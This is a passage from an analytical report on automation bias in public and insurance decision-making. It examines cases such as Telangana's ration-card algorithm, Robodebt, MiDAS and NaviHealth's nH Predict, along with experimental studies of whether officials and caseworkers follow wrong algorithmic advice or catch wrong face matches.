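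With help from a local charity, she found the car's registration number and then its real owner. The officials accepted that the system had made a mistake, but refused her again, saying the family's income was too high. The Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue, and that she qualified in any case as a widow over 60. By January 2024 she had gone more than seven years without subsidised rice, which costs one rupee a kilo with a card and about 40 without one.

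In her case, officials at first wrongly deferred to the flag about the car. They eventually overrode it, but this made no difference because they could replace it with another objection, which she would again have to disprove.

Officials may follow the system even when they are free to disagree with it. Officials in several Indian states told The Reporters' Collective, the journalists' group behind the investigation, that they follow the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". They have a point, since a shabby house proves little if a family has hidden its money, and a visit may not reveal much. But that doesn't justify ignoring a registration record that names a different owner. An official who treats every contradiction as another lie cannot discover that the flag is wrong.

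A 102-year-old man in the northern state of Haryana met an extreme form of this attitude after a similar system recorded him as dead and stopped his pension. In September 2022 he held a mock wedding procession to show that he was alive. His presence was at least as good as any document, as long as someone confirmed that he was the pensioner. The state's chief minister later admitted that 44,050 of the 63,353 pensioners removed by the system, about 70%, were eligible.

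Telangana's government has a serious argument for restricting officials' discretion. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in its technology department, said that in-person checks had been opaque and led to corruption. Officials who can override flags can also take bribes to approve ineligible people. Asking for written reasons is a sensible protection against this, but the risk of corruption does not explain why officials refused Bee after she brought them the evidence.

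### What re-verification found

In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India, in *S Q Masood vs State Of Telangana* (2022), ordered the state to verify in the field all of the roughly 1.9 million ration cards it had cancelled under central government directives from 2016. The petition, brought by an activist, said the cardholders had not had a chance to be heard. The court also ordered the state to explain what field checks, if any, it had made before cancelling the cards.

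The order does not mention Samagra Vedika, and the state may have cancelled many of those 1.9 million cards for reasons unrelated to a wrong match, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of the cancellations to the software.

By July 2022, the date of the latest public figures, the state had received 491,899 applications for re-verification and processed 205,734. It approved 15,471 of those processed, or 7.5%. The Pulitzer Center takes this to mean that at least 7.5% of the cancellations were wrong, and contrasts that figure with the state's claim that the software attaches a house or vehicle to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases.

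The two percentages measure different things. The 7.5% is a share of applicants whose applications had been processed, so it may be higher or lower than the rate for everyone who lost a card. People who knew they had been wronged had more reason to apply, which would raise the percentage. But some of the poorest may never have heard that they could apply, and Bee's experience suggests that officials sometimes turned down people who qualified. Still, the 15,471 approvals show that there were many thousands of mistaken refusals.

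The court had asked for a check of every cancelled card, but these figures count only people who applied, leaving out about 1.4 million cards. If the state checked only applicants' cards, the burden of proof remained on cardholders, as it had been before the order.

### Robodebt and MiDAS

In many cases under two older schemes, no official made a decision at all. Australia's Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, treated earnings as evenly spread, a rule that would give the wrong result for a fruit picker. Suppose a student earned 13,000 Australian dollars in six months of full-time work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Her wages average 500 dollars a fortnight over the year, so the software would count this as undeclared income for each fortnight she was on benefits and calculate that she owed money back.

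Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, compliance officers could ask employers for a recipient's payslips, which would have shown them any mistake in the income estimate. Robodebt left recipients to find the payslips themselves, sometimes for jobs that had ended years earlier. If they could not, the scheme kept the estimate it had made by averaging their income. The government eventually gave up debts against more than 400,000 people, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023.

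Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system screened unemployment claims for fraud. When a claimant's figures differed from an employer's, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the claimant no longer used. It treated a missing reply as grounds for finding fraud, with penalties of up to four times the disputed amount. An official could have checked whether the claimant had ever opened the message, or asked the employer which weeks the wages covered.

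Michigan later reviewed its fraud findings from those years. Of the about 40,000 that the computer had made alone, 85% were wrong, compared with 44% of the about 22,600 in which staff had some involvement. The cases may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to suggest that staff caught many mistakes. They were also involved in nearly 10,000 false findings of fraud.

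## What happens when insurers' staff disagree with a prediction?

Unlike HMRC's clerks, staff at NaviHealth, an American company that manages nursing-home care for health insurers, had the relevant evidence, because they could read patients' medical notes. Some argued that patients needed more care than a computer had predicted. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news site STAT, used internal documents and interviews with former staff to describe how the company responded.

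The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, a private alternative to Medicare, the US public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. UnitedHealth, the largest seller of these plans, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. A case manager enters the patient's diagnosis and other illnesses, then answers questions such as how much help the patient needs to get to the toilet. The software searches a database of six million past patients for similar people and returns an expected length of stay and a target discharge date. For a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, it predicted a stay of 17 days.

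The estimate is based on an average. Suppose that of ten similar patients, six need 12 days, two need 17 and two need 32. The average is 17 days, but two patients need almost twice that. The software can't pick out those two unless the case manager's answers set them apart. The medical notes may distinguish them, especially if they record an infection that began after the case manager ran the software.

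Past stays are also an imperfect measure of what patients needed. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies algorithmic bias at the University of California, Berkeley, told STAT that some people leave nursing homes because they can't pay or have poor insurance. NaviHealth's database includes other Medicare Advantage members, so some short stays in it may have ended because an insurer stopped paying.

### What the medical notes added

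The estimate for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, was 16.6 days. Her insurer, a NaviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. Notes from that month recorded that she was in severe pain and could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the estimate to argue that she had recovered enough. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative".

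Sometimes the evidence against a prediction was stronger. LeadingAge, which represents nursing homes, described a patient whose predicted stay was 13.2 days but whose prescription for intravenous medicine ran 16 days past that. The prescription was specific to this patient and gave an end date, and Medicare counts intravenous treatment as skilled care. In 2021, NaviHealth employees complained that the company's doctors had cut off patients in much the same position. A lawyer at the Medicare Rights Center cautioned that nobody could tell whether such denials broke the law without all the details of each case.

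Other notes deserve less trust because nursing homes have a history of keeping patients for as long as insurance would pay. A note that someone is "not ready" may come from a home that earns money from each extra day. Several former employees found nH Predict useful. One supported it because patients generally want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection.

In one training document, NaviHealth suggested that case managers ask "Why would this patient be any different?" when a nurse argued that it was unsafe for a patient to leave. The question is a good one if the case manager listens to the answer. A spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence, but case managers told STAT that its talking points glossed over real differences between patients.

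Case managers could only recommend a longer stay, and a NaviHealth doctor made the decision. When staff complained that one doctor kept rejecting their recommendations, a supervisor replied that the doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read every document. If the supervisor was right, the doctor may have rejected recommendations without reading the reasons for them.

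### A target of 1%

In 2022 NaviHealth set case managers a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days nH Predict projected, and in 2023 it cut this to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group, so if the software projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days.

Former employees said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. NaviHealth fired one of them, Amber Lynch, in 2023. She said the reasons included both her length-of-stay figures and late paperwork, so her case does not show that missing the target was enough to get someone fired.

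UnitedHealth replied that doctors make coverage decisions using Medicare's criteria, "not a tool or a performance goal". NaviHealth said that the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures, and that supervisors looked into the reasons when someone missed it. Those reasons matter a great deal, because the number alone cannot separate good work from bad. Take three invented case managers, each with ten patients and 100 projected days:

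| What the case manager does | Total days | Target of 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the notes and keeps one patient six more days to finish intravenous antibiotics | 106 | Missed |
| Forgets to arrange transport, so three patients each stay two days longer than they need | 106 | Missed |
| Sends everyone home on the projected date, including the patient on antibiotics | 100 | Met |

A case manager who correctly overrides the prediction gets the same score as one who carelessly causes a delay, and the only one of the three who meets the target is the one who wrongly defers to the prediction.

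Even if the target applies to an average, a case manager can miss it by chance. Patients who leave early reliably offset those who need longer only over a very large number of patients, and only if the software is right on average. Suppose the average stay is 17 days and patients' needs differ from the estimate with a standard deviation of eight days. A case manager who handled 500 patients a year and made every decision correctly would still miss a 1% target about one year in three, and a 3% target about one year in thirteen. Chance would largely cancel out in a company-wide figure, but an internal document listed the target among an individual case manager's goals.

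Under that document, "short stays" also counted towards the 1%, including those of patients who quickly went back to hospital. A case manager's figures could therefore improve when a patient got worse.

### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* by Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Lokken's estate and other patients are suing UnitedHealth on behalf of a proposed nationwide class.

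A judge dismissed most of the claims but let the breach of contract claims continue. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs say that nH Predict made them instead. The company says doctors signed the denials, so the outcome may depend largely on whether those doctors exercised any judgement of their own.

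In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over records that could help answer this question (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They include its policies on nursing-home claims since 2017, its analyses of nH Predict, and performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff and doctors who make recommendations about care. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. That matters little for studying deference, because the personnel records are more likely to show what happened to staff who asked for longer stays.

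UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. Its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, rejects the whole paragraph alleging that it used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion and fired those who deviated. NaviHealth had already discussed the target with STAT as one of its measures, so the dispute is probably more about the target's purpose and consequences than about whether it existed.

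The case is still far from trial. On 1 September the judge allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new dates, according to the court's *Scheduling Order* (2026). These may be later than the dates set in May. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and said the case should be ready for trial in December 2027.

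The new defence concerns the plaintiffs' argument that members overpaid for their insurance. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition* (2026) says that people would not have paid the same premiums if they had known about nH Predict. If the court accepts this, it could award damages without finding out how often the predictions were wrong.

### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The lawsuit is best known for its claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) bases this on an allegation that patients win more than 90% of the time when they challenge a denial. It also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If so, the results of those appeals provide almost no evidence about the denials that weren't appealed.

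The complaint's 0.2% figure is a poor fit because it comes from a study of a different market, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. KFF, a health policy research organisation, provides better figures for Medicare Advantage in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), which analyses requests for approval before treatment. In 2024 insurers denied 4.1 million of these requests (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

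This means insurers reversed about 9% of all denials. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of denials that were wrong is between 9%, if all the denials nobody appealed were correct, and 98%, if none of them were. Reversal rates alone can't narrow this range because, as with the cancelled ration cards in Telangana, the people who challenged a decision may not be typical of those who didn't.

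Appeals don't always reach the right answer either. KFF points out that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the necessary paperwork, so the denial may have been reasonable on the evidence available. A failed appeal can also be misleading. Dolores Millam's doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks, but nH Predict projected 15 days. She lost her first two appeals against UnitedHealthcare's decision to stop paying before a judge ordered the company to pay in full.

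Even a perfect count of wrong denials would not give an error rate for nH Predict. KFF's figures cover many kinds of care, including chemotherapy and hospital stays, and mostly concern whether care may begin. The best-known complaints about nH Predict are about when care should end. Measuring the software's accuracy would require comparing the days of care it projected with the days patients turned out to need. NaviHealth could not point STAT to any peer-reviewed study that had done this.

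High reversal rates are still a serious warning. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined requests for admission to nursing homes. Insurers reversed 95% of the denials that people appealed, according to the American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*. The inspector general concluded that some patients were initially refused care they needed. The appeals took six days on average, according to AHCA/NCAL's *New Government Reports Show High Denial and Overturn Rates*, and a patient waiting for a nursing-home place may have to spend those days in hospital.

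Winning an appeal may also bring only a short reprieve. Gloria Bent twice overturned NaviHealth's attempts to end her husband's nursing-home care after brain surgery. A third denial came days later, and she lost that appeal, so the denial would count as correct in appeal statistics. Her husband went home with a fever, was back in hospital by the next day, and spent three weeks there recovering from bacterial meningitis. NaviHealth declined to comment on his care.

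### Cigna's one-second reviews

PxDx, a system used by the insurer Cigna, checks whether the procedure on a claim is one that Cigna accepts for the patient's diagnosis. It applies a fixed list and makes no prediction. If the procedure doesn't match the diagnosis, the claim goes to a doctor to sign off the denial. Potter reports that the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Cigna allege that doctors signed off denials in batches, at about one claim a second. ProPublica, which revealed the practice in 2023, put the average at 1.2 seconds per claim over more than 300,000 denials in two months.

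Cigna responded that PxDx is simple sorting software, not artificial intelligence, and that the reviews cover routine, low-cost procedures after treatment, so nobody goes without care because of them. This is a fair distinction from NaviHealth, whose denials could send a patient home. But a patient may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor can't open a medical file in a second, let alone find a reason to disagree. A doctor's opinion adds little if the problem is only a mistyped code, but if the denial rests on medical need, the doctor's signature implies a review that could hardly have taken place.

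### Have new rules changed the decisions?

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide whether care is medically necessary based on each patient's circumstances. Insurers may not rely on an algorithm that ignores those circumstances, and their criteria may not be stricter than traditional Medicare's. The agency that runs Medicare told STAT that insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but "that prediction alone" cannot justify ending care. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

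An insurer could formally comply with the rule by having a doctor sign each denial, just as a police officer can satisfy a rule that a match is only a lead by citing evidence that repeats the match. The rule could be enforced against a denial that cited only the projected date, but it would be much harder to enforce against a doctor who had read the notes knowing that the company wanted the patient out by Friday. In *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations warned that reviewers could face pressure to rubber-stamp an algorithm's recommendations, and asked for stronger rules against this.

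Some states have gone further. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and it bars insurers from letting software decide from group data alone. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgement, which seems to rule out signing denials in batches. But these laws do little for NaviHealth's patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. The judge in the Lokken case dismissed several state-law claims for that reason.

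The available figures give little sign that the federal rule reduced denials. Across Medicare Advantage, insurers denied 6.4% of requests in 2023 and 7.7% in 2024, the rule's first year. Humana, another NaviHealth client, refused 6.3% of requests for nursing-home admission in 2022 and 13.5% in June 2024, according to two senators' letter in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal). The rule may have prevented a larger rise, and denial rates don't measure whether a doctor considered the patient's notes.

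UnitedHealthcare's figures from before the rule are just as hard to interpret. Senate staff found that its denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, as NaviHealth took on more of the work. But the company was automating several steps at once. According to minutes from a test of one of its other models, extra denials resulted from evidence that the original reviewers had missed. If that was correct, some of the new denials were right.

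Figures on how often insurers end nursing-home stays early would be more useful, since those decisions involve both a projected date and a patient's notes. In 2026, the senators asked Humana, UnitedHealthcare and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, for these figures. They also asked how many patients won an appeal and then received another notice ending their care, as Gary Bent did.

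## Do officials follow wrong advice in research studies?

Researchers can study deference more directly than through appeal figures and denial rates. They can give people advice that conflicts with other evidence, or find a workplace where a system gave wrong advice for a known reason. In most of the studies below, people overrode the advice more readily than one would expect from the cases of Jason Killinger or Bismillah Bee. But no official in these studies had to choose between a flag and a document that the flagged person had handed over.

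### Do people trust an algorithm more than an expert?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked people in the Netherlands to imagine sitting on the board of a school that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Participants saw a human resources officer's short written assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well she would perform. The lowest score and the worst assessment always went to different teachers. The teacher with the lowest score, a 4, had a good or middling assessment.

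Half the participants, chosen at random, read that an algorithm had produced the scores, and the other half read that consultants had. Both groups were told that the scores were 95% accurate. The researchers counted participants as following the score if they dismissed the teacher with the 4. They expected automation bias to make this more common in the algorithm group.

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
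|---|---|---|
| 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among members of the public, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Civil servants were clearly less willing to follow the algorithm than to follow the consultants, and their odds of following it were about half as high.

The score had little influence. In the first two experiments combined, 11.1% of the algorithm group dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, but 9.0% dismissed the teacher whom neither source had ranked last. Some of the people who appeared to follow the algorithm may have been guessing.

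It is less clear that overriding the score was the right choice, because the teachers were invented and had no true level of ability to compare it with. A participant who took the 95% seriously had a decent argument for trusting the score over one colleague's remarks. The experiments therefore measured which source people preferred and provide no evidence about whether people can tell when a system is wrong.

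### Advice that fits a stereotype or a hunch

In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence. Some participants saw a Dutch surname for the low-scoring teacher, and others saw El Amrani, a surname common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when the teacher was named El Amrani and 8.6% when she had a Dutch surname.

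This is fairly weak evidence. If the name made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the predicted direction about 4% of the time. Most of the gap also came from the consultants' scores (12.9% against 6.2%), with little difference for the algorithm's scores (11.6% against 10.6%). The contrast between those two gaps could also be due to chance, but the experiment does little to show that people follow an algorithm's advice selectively.

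The civil servants did the reverse, following the score against El Amrani 5.0% of the time and against a teacher with a Dutch name 8.3% of the time. They answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused many families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal unprompted when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

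Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. They also consider whether professional training helps civil servants resist prejudice, and whether participants gave the answers they thought looked best because a government-owned panel had invited them. Training seems the weakest explanation, as the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax officials' own investigations had been discriminatory too.

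It is harder to tell whether participants were really alert or were being polite. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% followed the consultants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. That suggests the scandal did reduce trust in algorithms, but it doesn't explain how participants treated El Amrani. Nobody had given civil servants the same task before the scandal, so their answers can't be compared with earlier ones.

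Officials may also favour advice that fits their professional judgement. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three scenarios each and collected 294 responses. In each scenario, an offender was fleeing after a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and the officer had to choose between two places to cut off the escape. The researchers had learned from interviews which place police would normally favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, it was the one near the motorway, because robbers usually leave in fast cars. A mock AI system recommended the favoured place to some officers and the other place to the rest.

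Officers rated their trust in the recommendation on a scale from 1 to 7. Their ratings were only about 0.4 points lower when it went against normal police judgement, and still averaged between 4.7 and 5.0, above the middle of the scale. Each extra point of trust was associated with odds of following the advice that were a little over a quarter higher. By that estimate, a drop of 0.4 points would cut the odds by only about 9%.

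Some officers also saw a one-sentence explanation, for example that robbers often flee by motorway. The explanations raised trust by about 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant. But the study was too small to rule out an increase as large as 0.4 points, which would make explanations as important as agreement.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examined advice that was biased by design. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Germany and Italy, who were not officials but make similar decisions about people. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals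 earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of them worked alone. Another third had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

According to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues, the professionals followed the advice 55% of the time, whether or not it was biased. If they had decided by tossing a coin, they would have followed it 50% of the time. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission unit that publicised the project, reported that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that overseers were just as likely to follow a biased program as a fair one. Both statements are true, but a reader who saw only the second might think that people had often followed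 the biased program.

Even so, this slight influence changed who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women, those using the fair program favoured neither sex, and those using the biased program favoured men. A system can therefore do harm even if people don't often defer to it, as long as it sways many close decisions in the same direction. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either program every time.

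### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a test with real decisions and mistakes. Staff on its child-abuse hotline decide which calls to investigate. Since August 2016, software has helped them by scoring each case from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children are to be the subject of another call or to be placed in care. If the score for placement in care is 18 or higher, the software flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate it.

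The county later discovered that the software had been reading some facts about families' histories as zero, which made some scores too low and others too high. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, worked out what each score should have been and compared it with the score the screeners saw and what they did.

Screeners investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those the software had flagged by mistake. They were even better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases showing scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other families in that range.

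The screeners knew what the caller had said, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had time to look, and they had learned to read those records before the software existed. The software gave them a number without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but it might also have led screeners to think they didn't need to open the records.

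A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from what the software would have calculated from the right data. A correctly calculated score could still be wrong about a particular child.

The fall from 66% to 57% shows that screeners could tell many good flags from bad ones, but the bad flags may still have influenced them. Measuring that influence requires an estimate of how many of the same cases they would have investigated without a flag. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) estimated this in a later paper with the same main title, by comparing cases with similar correct scores and similar allegations. A mistaken flag roughly doubled the odds of an investigation. Those investigations had about a quarter of the usual odds of leading to services or a reopened case, so many were probably unnecessary.

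The first estimate is compatible with anything from no effect to a fourfold increase, and neither estimate meets the strict threshold for statistical significance that the researchers had set. They also warn that the fault did not occur at random, so screeners may have been reacting to some other difference between the cases. They describe the result as a slight tendency towards automation bias, which seems about right. The hotline is therefore better evidence that staff can catch errors than that they catch all of them.

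### Staff who override nearly everything

For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 people in children's services in Britain and the United States whose employers had bought or built a risk tool. Nine described combining the tool with their own judgement, five described ignoring it, and one deferred to it (some fell into more than one group). Five weren't using their tool at the time, so they could only say what they expected to do.

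Interviews are a poor way to detect deference, because people may not notice it in themselves. The one interviewee Snow classed as deferring had said that even five risk flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with five flags whom the interviewee knew and had no worries about, the interviewee said she would investigate immediately. Snow thinks this may have been caution about children rather than faith in the tool.

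Recordings avoid some of this problem. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The transcripts cover 207 reports and date from soon after the county introduced a risk score, before the pandemic moved the meetings online. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score, and those teams opened it only after discussing the report and reaching a first view.

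The score changed a decision only twice. Both times it was high, a 16 and a 20, and the team had someone look into a report it had planned to close. The researchers found no statistical link between scores and decisions. One caseworker said, "For the most part it doesn't change what I think." Teams welcomed a score that agreed with them, ignored one in the middle of the range and found reasons to discount one that disagreed.

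Some of the teams' reasons for discounting scores were good. They discounted one high score because it seemed to reflect allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight. Other reasons were mistaken. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had affected the score, but the software didn't use them. They also ignored the figures displayed beside the score, which showed that a child scoring 20 had a 35% chance of removal from home within two years, compared with less than 5% for a child scoring below 9. Some of these teams were probably overriding scores that deserved more weight, but the transcripts don't show what happened to the children, so nobody can say how many teams did this.

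Staff behaved very differently at another child-welfare agency, where the law required them to use algorithms. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a two-year study in which caseworkers there relied heavily on these tools to choose foster carers and assess the risk of sex trafficking. One tool rated children's mental health needs, and its ratings affected foster parents' pay. Good foster homes were scarce, so caseworkers often manipulated the ratings to raise the pay. They were overriding the system by changing its inputs, although the final decisions alone would make them appear to be following it.

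### What contradicted the advice?

These studies differ in what people had to set against the system, and in whether anyone knew that the advice was wrong.

| Study | What the system provided | What could contradict it | Was the advice wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | A score for a teacher | A colleague's written opinion | No right answer existed |
| Selten and colleagues | A place to cut off an escape | The officer's own judgement | No right answer existed |
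| Gaudeul and colleagues | Grades for applicants | The professional's own preferences | One program was biased, but following it paid |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | A risk score, sometimes with a flag | The call and the county's records | Yes, where the fault had changed the score |
| Snow | Risk flags, scores or a written brief | The worker's own experience | Mostly invented cases |
| Eiermann and colleagues | A risk score | The team's reading of the report | Unknown |

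The hotline study was the only one in which officials had records that could show the system was mistaken, and those records belonged to the agency. In the other studies, the conflict was mostly between an opinion and a score. Every study except the police one concerned predictions or warnings about risk or performance, whereas a licence that contradicts a face match raises a question about who someone is now. An official can often settle that question with a phone call, which should make it easier to override the system correctly than it was for the hotline's screeners. But the licence comes from the person under suspicion, which should make a correct override harder.

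Caseworkers in Douglas County trusted statements from police officers and healthcare workers but repeatedly doubted those from adults in the middle of a divorce. Like those adults, a traveller at a border desk or a claimant on a helpline has an obvious interest in the outcome. None of the studies tested whether officials give less weight to a sound document for that reason. Face-matching experiments are closer to the problem at the counter in one respect, because each pair of photographs has a right answer.

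### Why do the real cases look worse?

Part of the difference is only apparent, because most cases that become public are failures. Suppose officials follow 5% of false flags, about the rate at which the Dutch civil servants followed the algorithm. If a country's agencies produce 100,000 false flags a year, 5,000 people will suffer from a wrong decision. A few of them will end up in the news, while the 95,000 correct overrides will attract no attention.

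Lack of time explains some of the rest, but less than one might think. It is the obvious reason for Cigna's one-second reviews. But the teams in Douglas County spent only about 12 minutes on the average report and still overrode the score, while Officer Jager took about twice as long to decide to jail Killinger.

High stakes don't seem to make people defer either. Child-welfare staff often overrode their tools when deciding whether to investigate reports of child abuse. Which mistake would look worse afterwards seems to matter more. Both changes of mind in Douglas County were towards investigating, and so was the one case of deference among Snow's interviewees. None of those interviewees described dropping a concern because a tool gave a low score. The hotline's screeners corrected underestimates across the whole range of scores, but their correction of overestimates was clear only at the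 top.

Officials may therefore resist a reassuring system more than an alarming one. This would fit the cases well. Face matches and fraud flags are alarms, and an officer who overrides a face match risks releasing a wanted man. NaviHealth's predictions were reassuring because they implied that a patient would soon be well enough to leave. Its case managers did object to them, and the company set a target that discouraged objections. The studies support this explanation more than any other, although nearly all of that support comes from child welfare, where caution is part of the job.

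Public scrutiny probably led officials in some of the studies to defer less than they normally would. The Dutch civil servants had just seen a government fall over an algorithm, and the caseworkers in Colorado knew that researchers were recording them. But scrutiny alone does not prevent deference. Jager deferred while wearing a body camera, which recorded him explaining his reasoning at some length.

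In some cases, people are much less likely to follow wrong advice when they can easily see the evidence against it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc put the score and the written assessment side by side in one small table, so the conflict was hard to miss. If the school board had seen only the scores, far more members would surely have dismissed the teacher with the 4. HMRC's temporary staff had no payroll record to look at when they stopped a family's child benefit. Difficulty seeing the evidence doesn't explain what happened in Reno, where Jager had both licences in his possession.

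The remaining difference is whether people can be blamed for going against the system. Participants in the school experiment didn't have to justify their choice to anyone, whereas officials in Telangana had to give written reasons for overriding the system, and NaviHealth's staff could lose their jobs for doing so. Only the hotline study had a comparable obstacle. Screeners there needed a supervisor's approval to override a flag, and the signs of automation bias appeared in exactly those cases. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to close a report "because of the score". The professionals in Germany and Italy told interviewers that they would put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness.

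In earlier research cited by Fogliato and colleagues, however, holding people socially accountable reduced automation bias. Both findings could hold if people check more carefully when they must answer for wrong decisions, and less carefully when they must answer only for departing from the system. Researchers could easily test this by randomly varying what officials must justify, but none of these studies did.

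Experience with the system may also matter. Participants in the school experiment saw the score only once. Automation bias is best documented in aviation and healthcare, where people use reliable systems every day, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect officials to defer more as they get used to algorithms that are usually right. The London officers whose alerts in January 2026 all proved correct had good reason to trust the next alert, and they had no recent practice in overriding false ones.

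## Can people catch a wrong face match?

Agencies that use face recognition often have a person check the result, partly to catch the software's mistakes. Researchers can measure how well this works in tests where they know whether each pair of photographs shows the same person.

### How well people match strangers' faces

People easily match faces they know but do much worse with strangers. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reviews earlier tests in which people got 10 to 20% of pairs wrong with good photographs. Error rates above 30% are common when the photographs vary as much as they do in real checks.

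Checking faces every day does not reliably make people better at it. In one of those tests, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, and individual officers scored between 57% and 95%, where guessing would score 50%. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) mentions similar results for notaries and supermarket cashiers. In another study, German passport officers beat novices, but those who had been in the job longer did worse, so the officers' advantage may have come from their initial training. The exceptions are forensic examiners, who may spend weeks on one comparison, and "super-recognisers", who are unusually good with faces.

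An officer who is bad at matching faces may not know it. When Mueller and colleagues asked 56 Londoners how well they had done on a matching test, their answers were only weakly related to their scores (a correlation of 0.34, where 1 would be perfect).

Impostors are also harder to catch when they are rare, as they are at a real passport desk. In an earlier experiment, people missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of all pairs were mismatched, but nearly 50% when one pair in ten was.

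### What a label does to judgement

Howard and colleagues tested how seeing an answer first affects people's judgments of face pairs. They gave 376 volunteers a booklet of 12 difficult pairs, then excluded 33 who had misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities. About a third of the rest saw only the faces. The others saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from a computer or from another person. Each pair had the "same" label in half of the booklets and the "different" label in the other half, so the labels did not indicate the correct answer.

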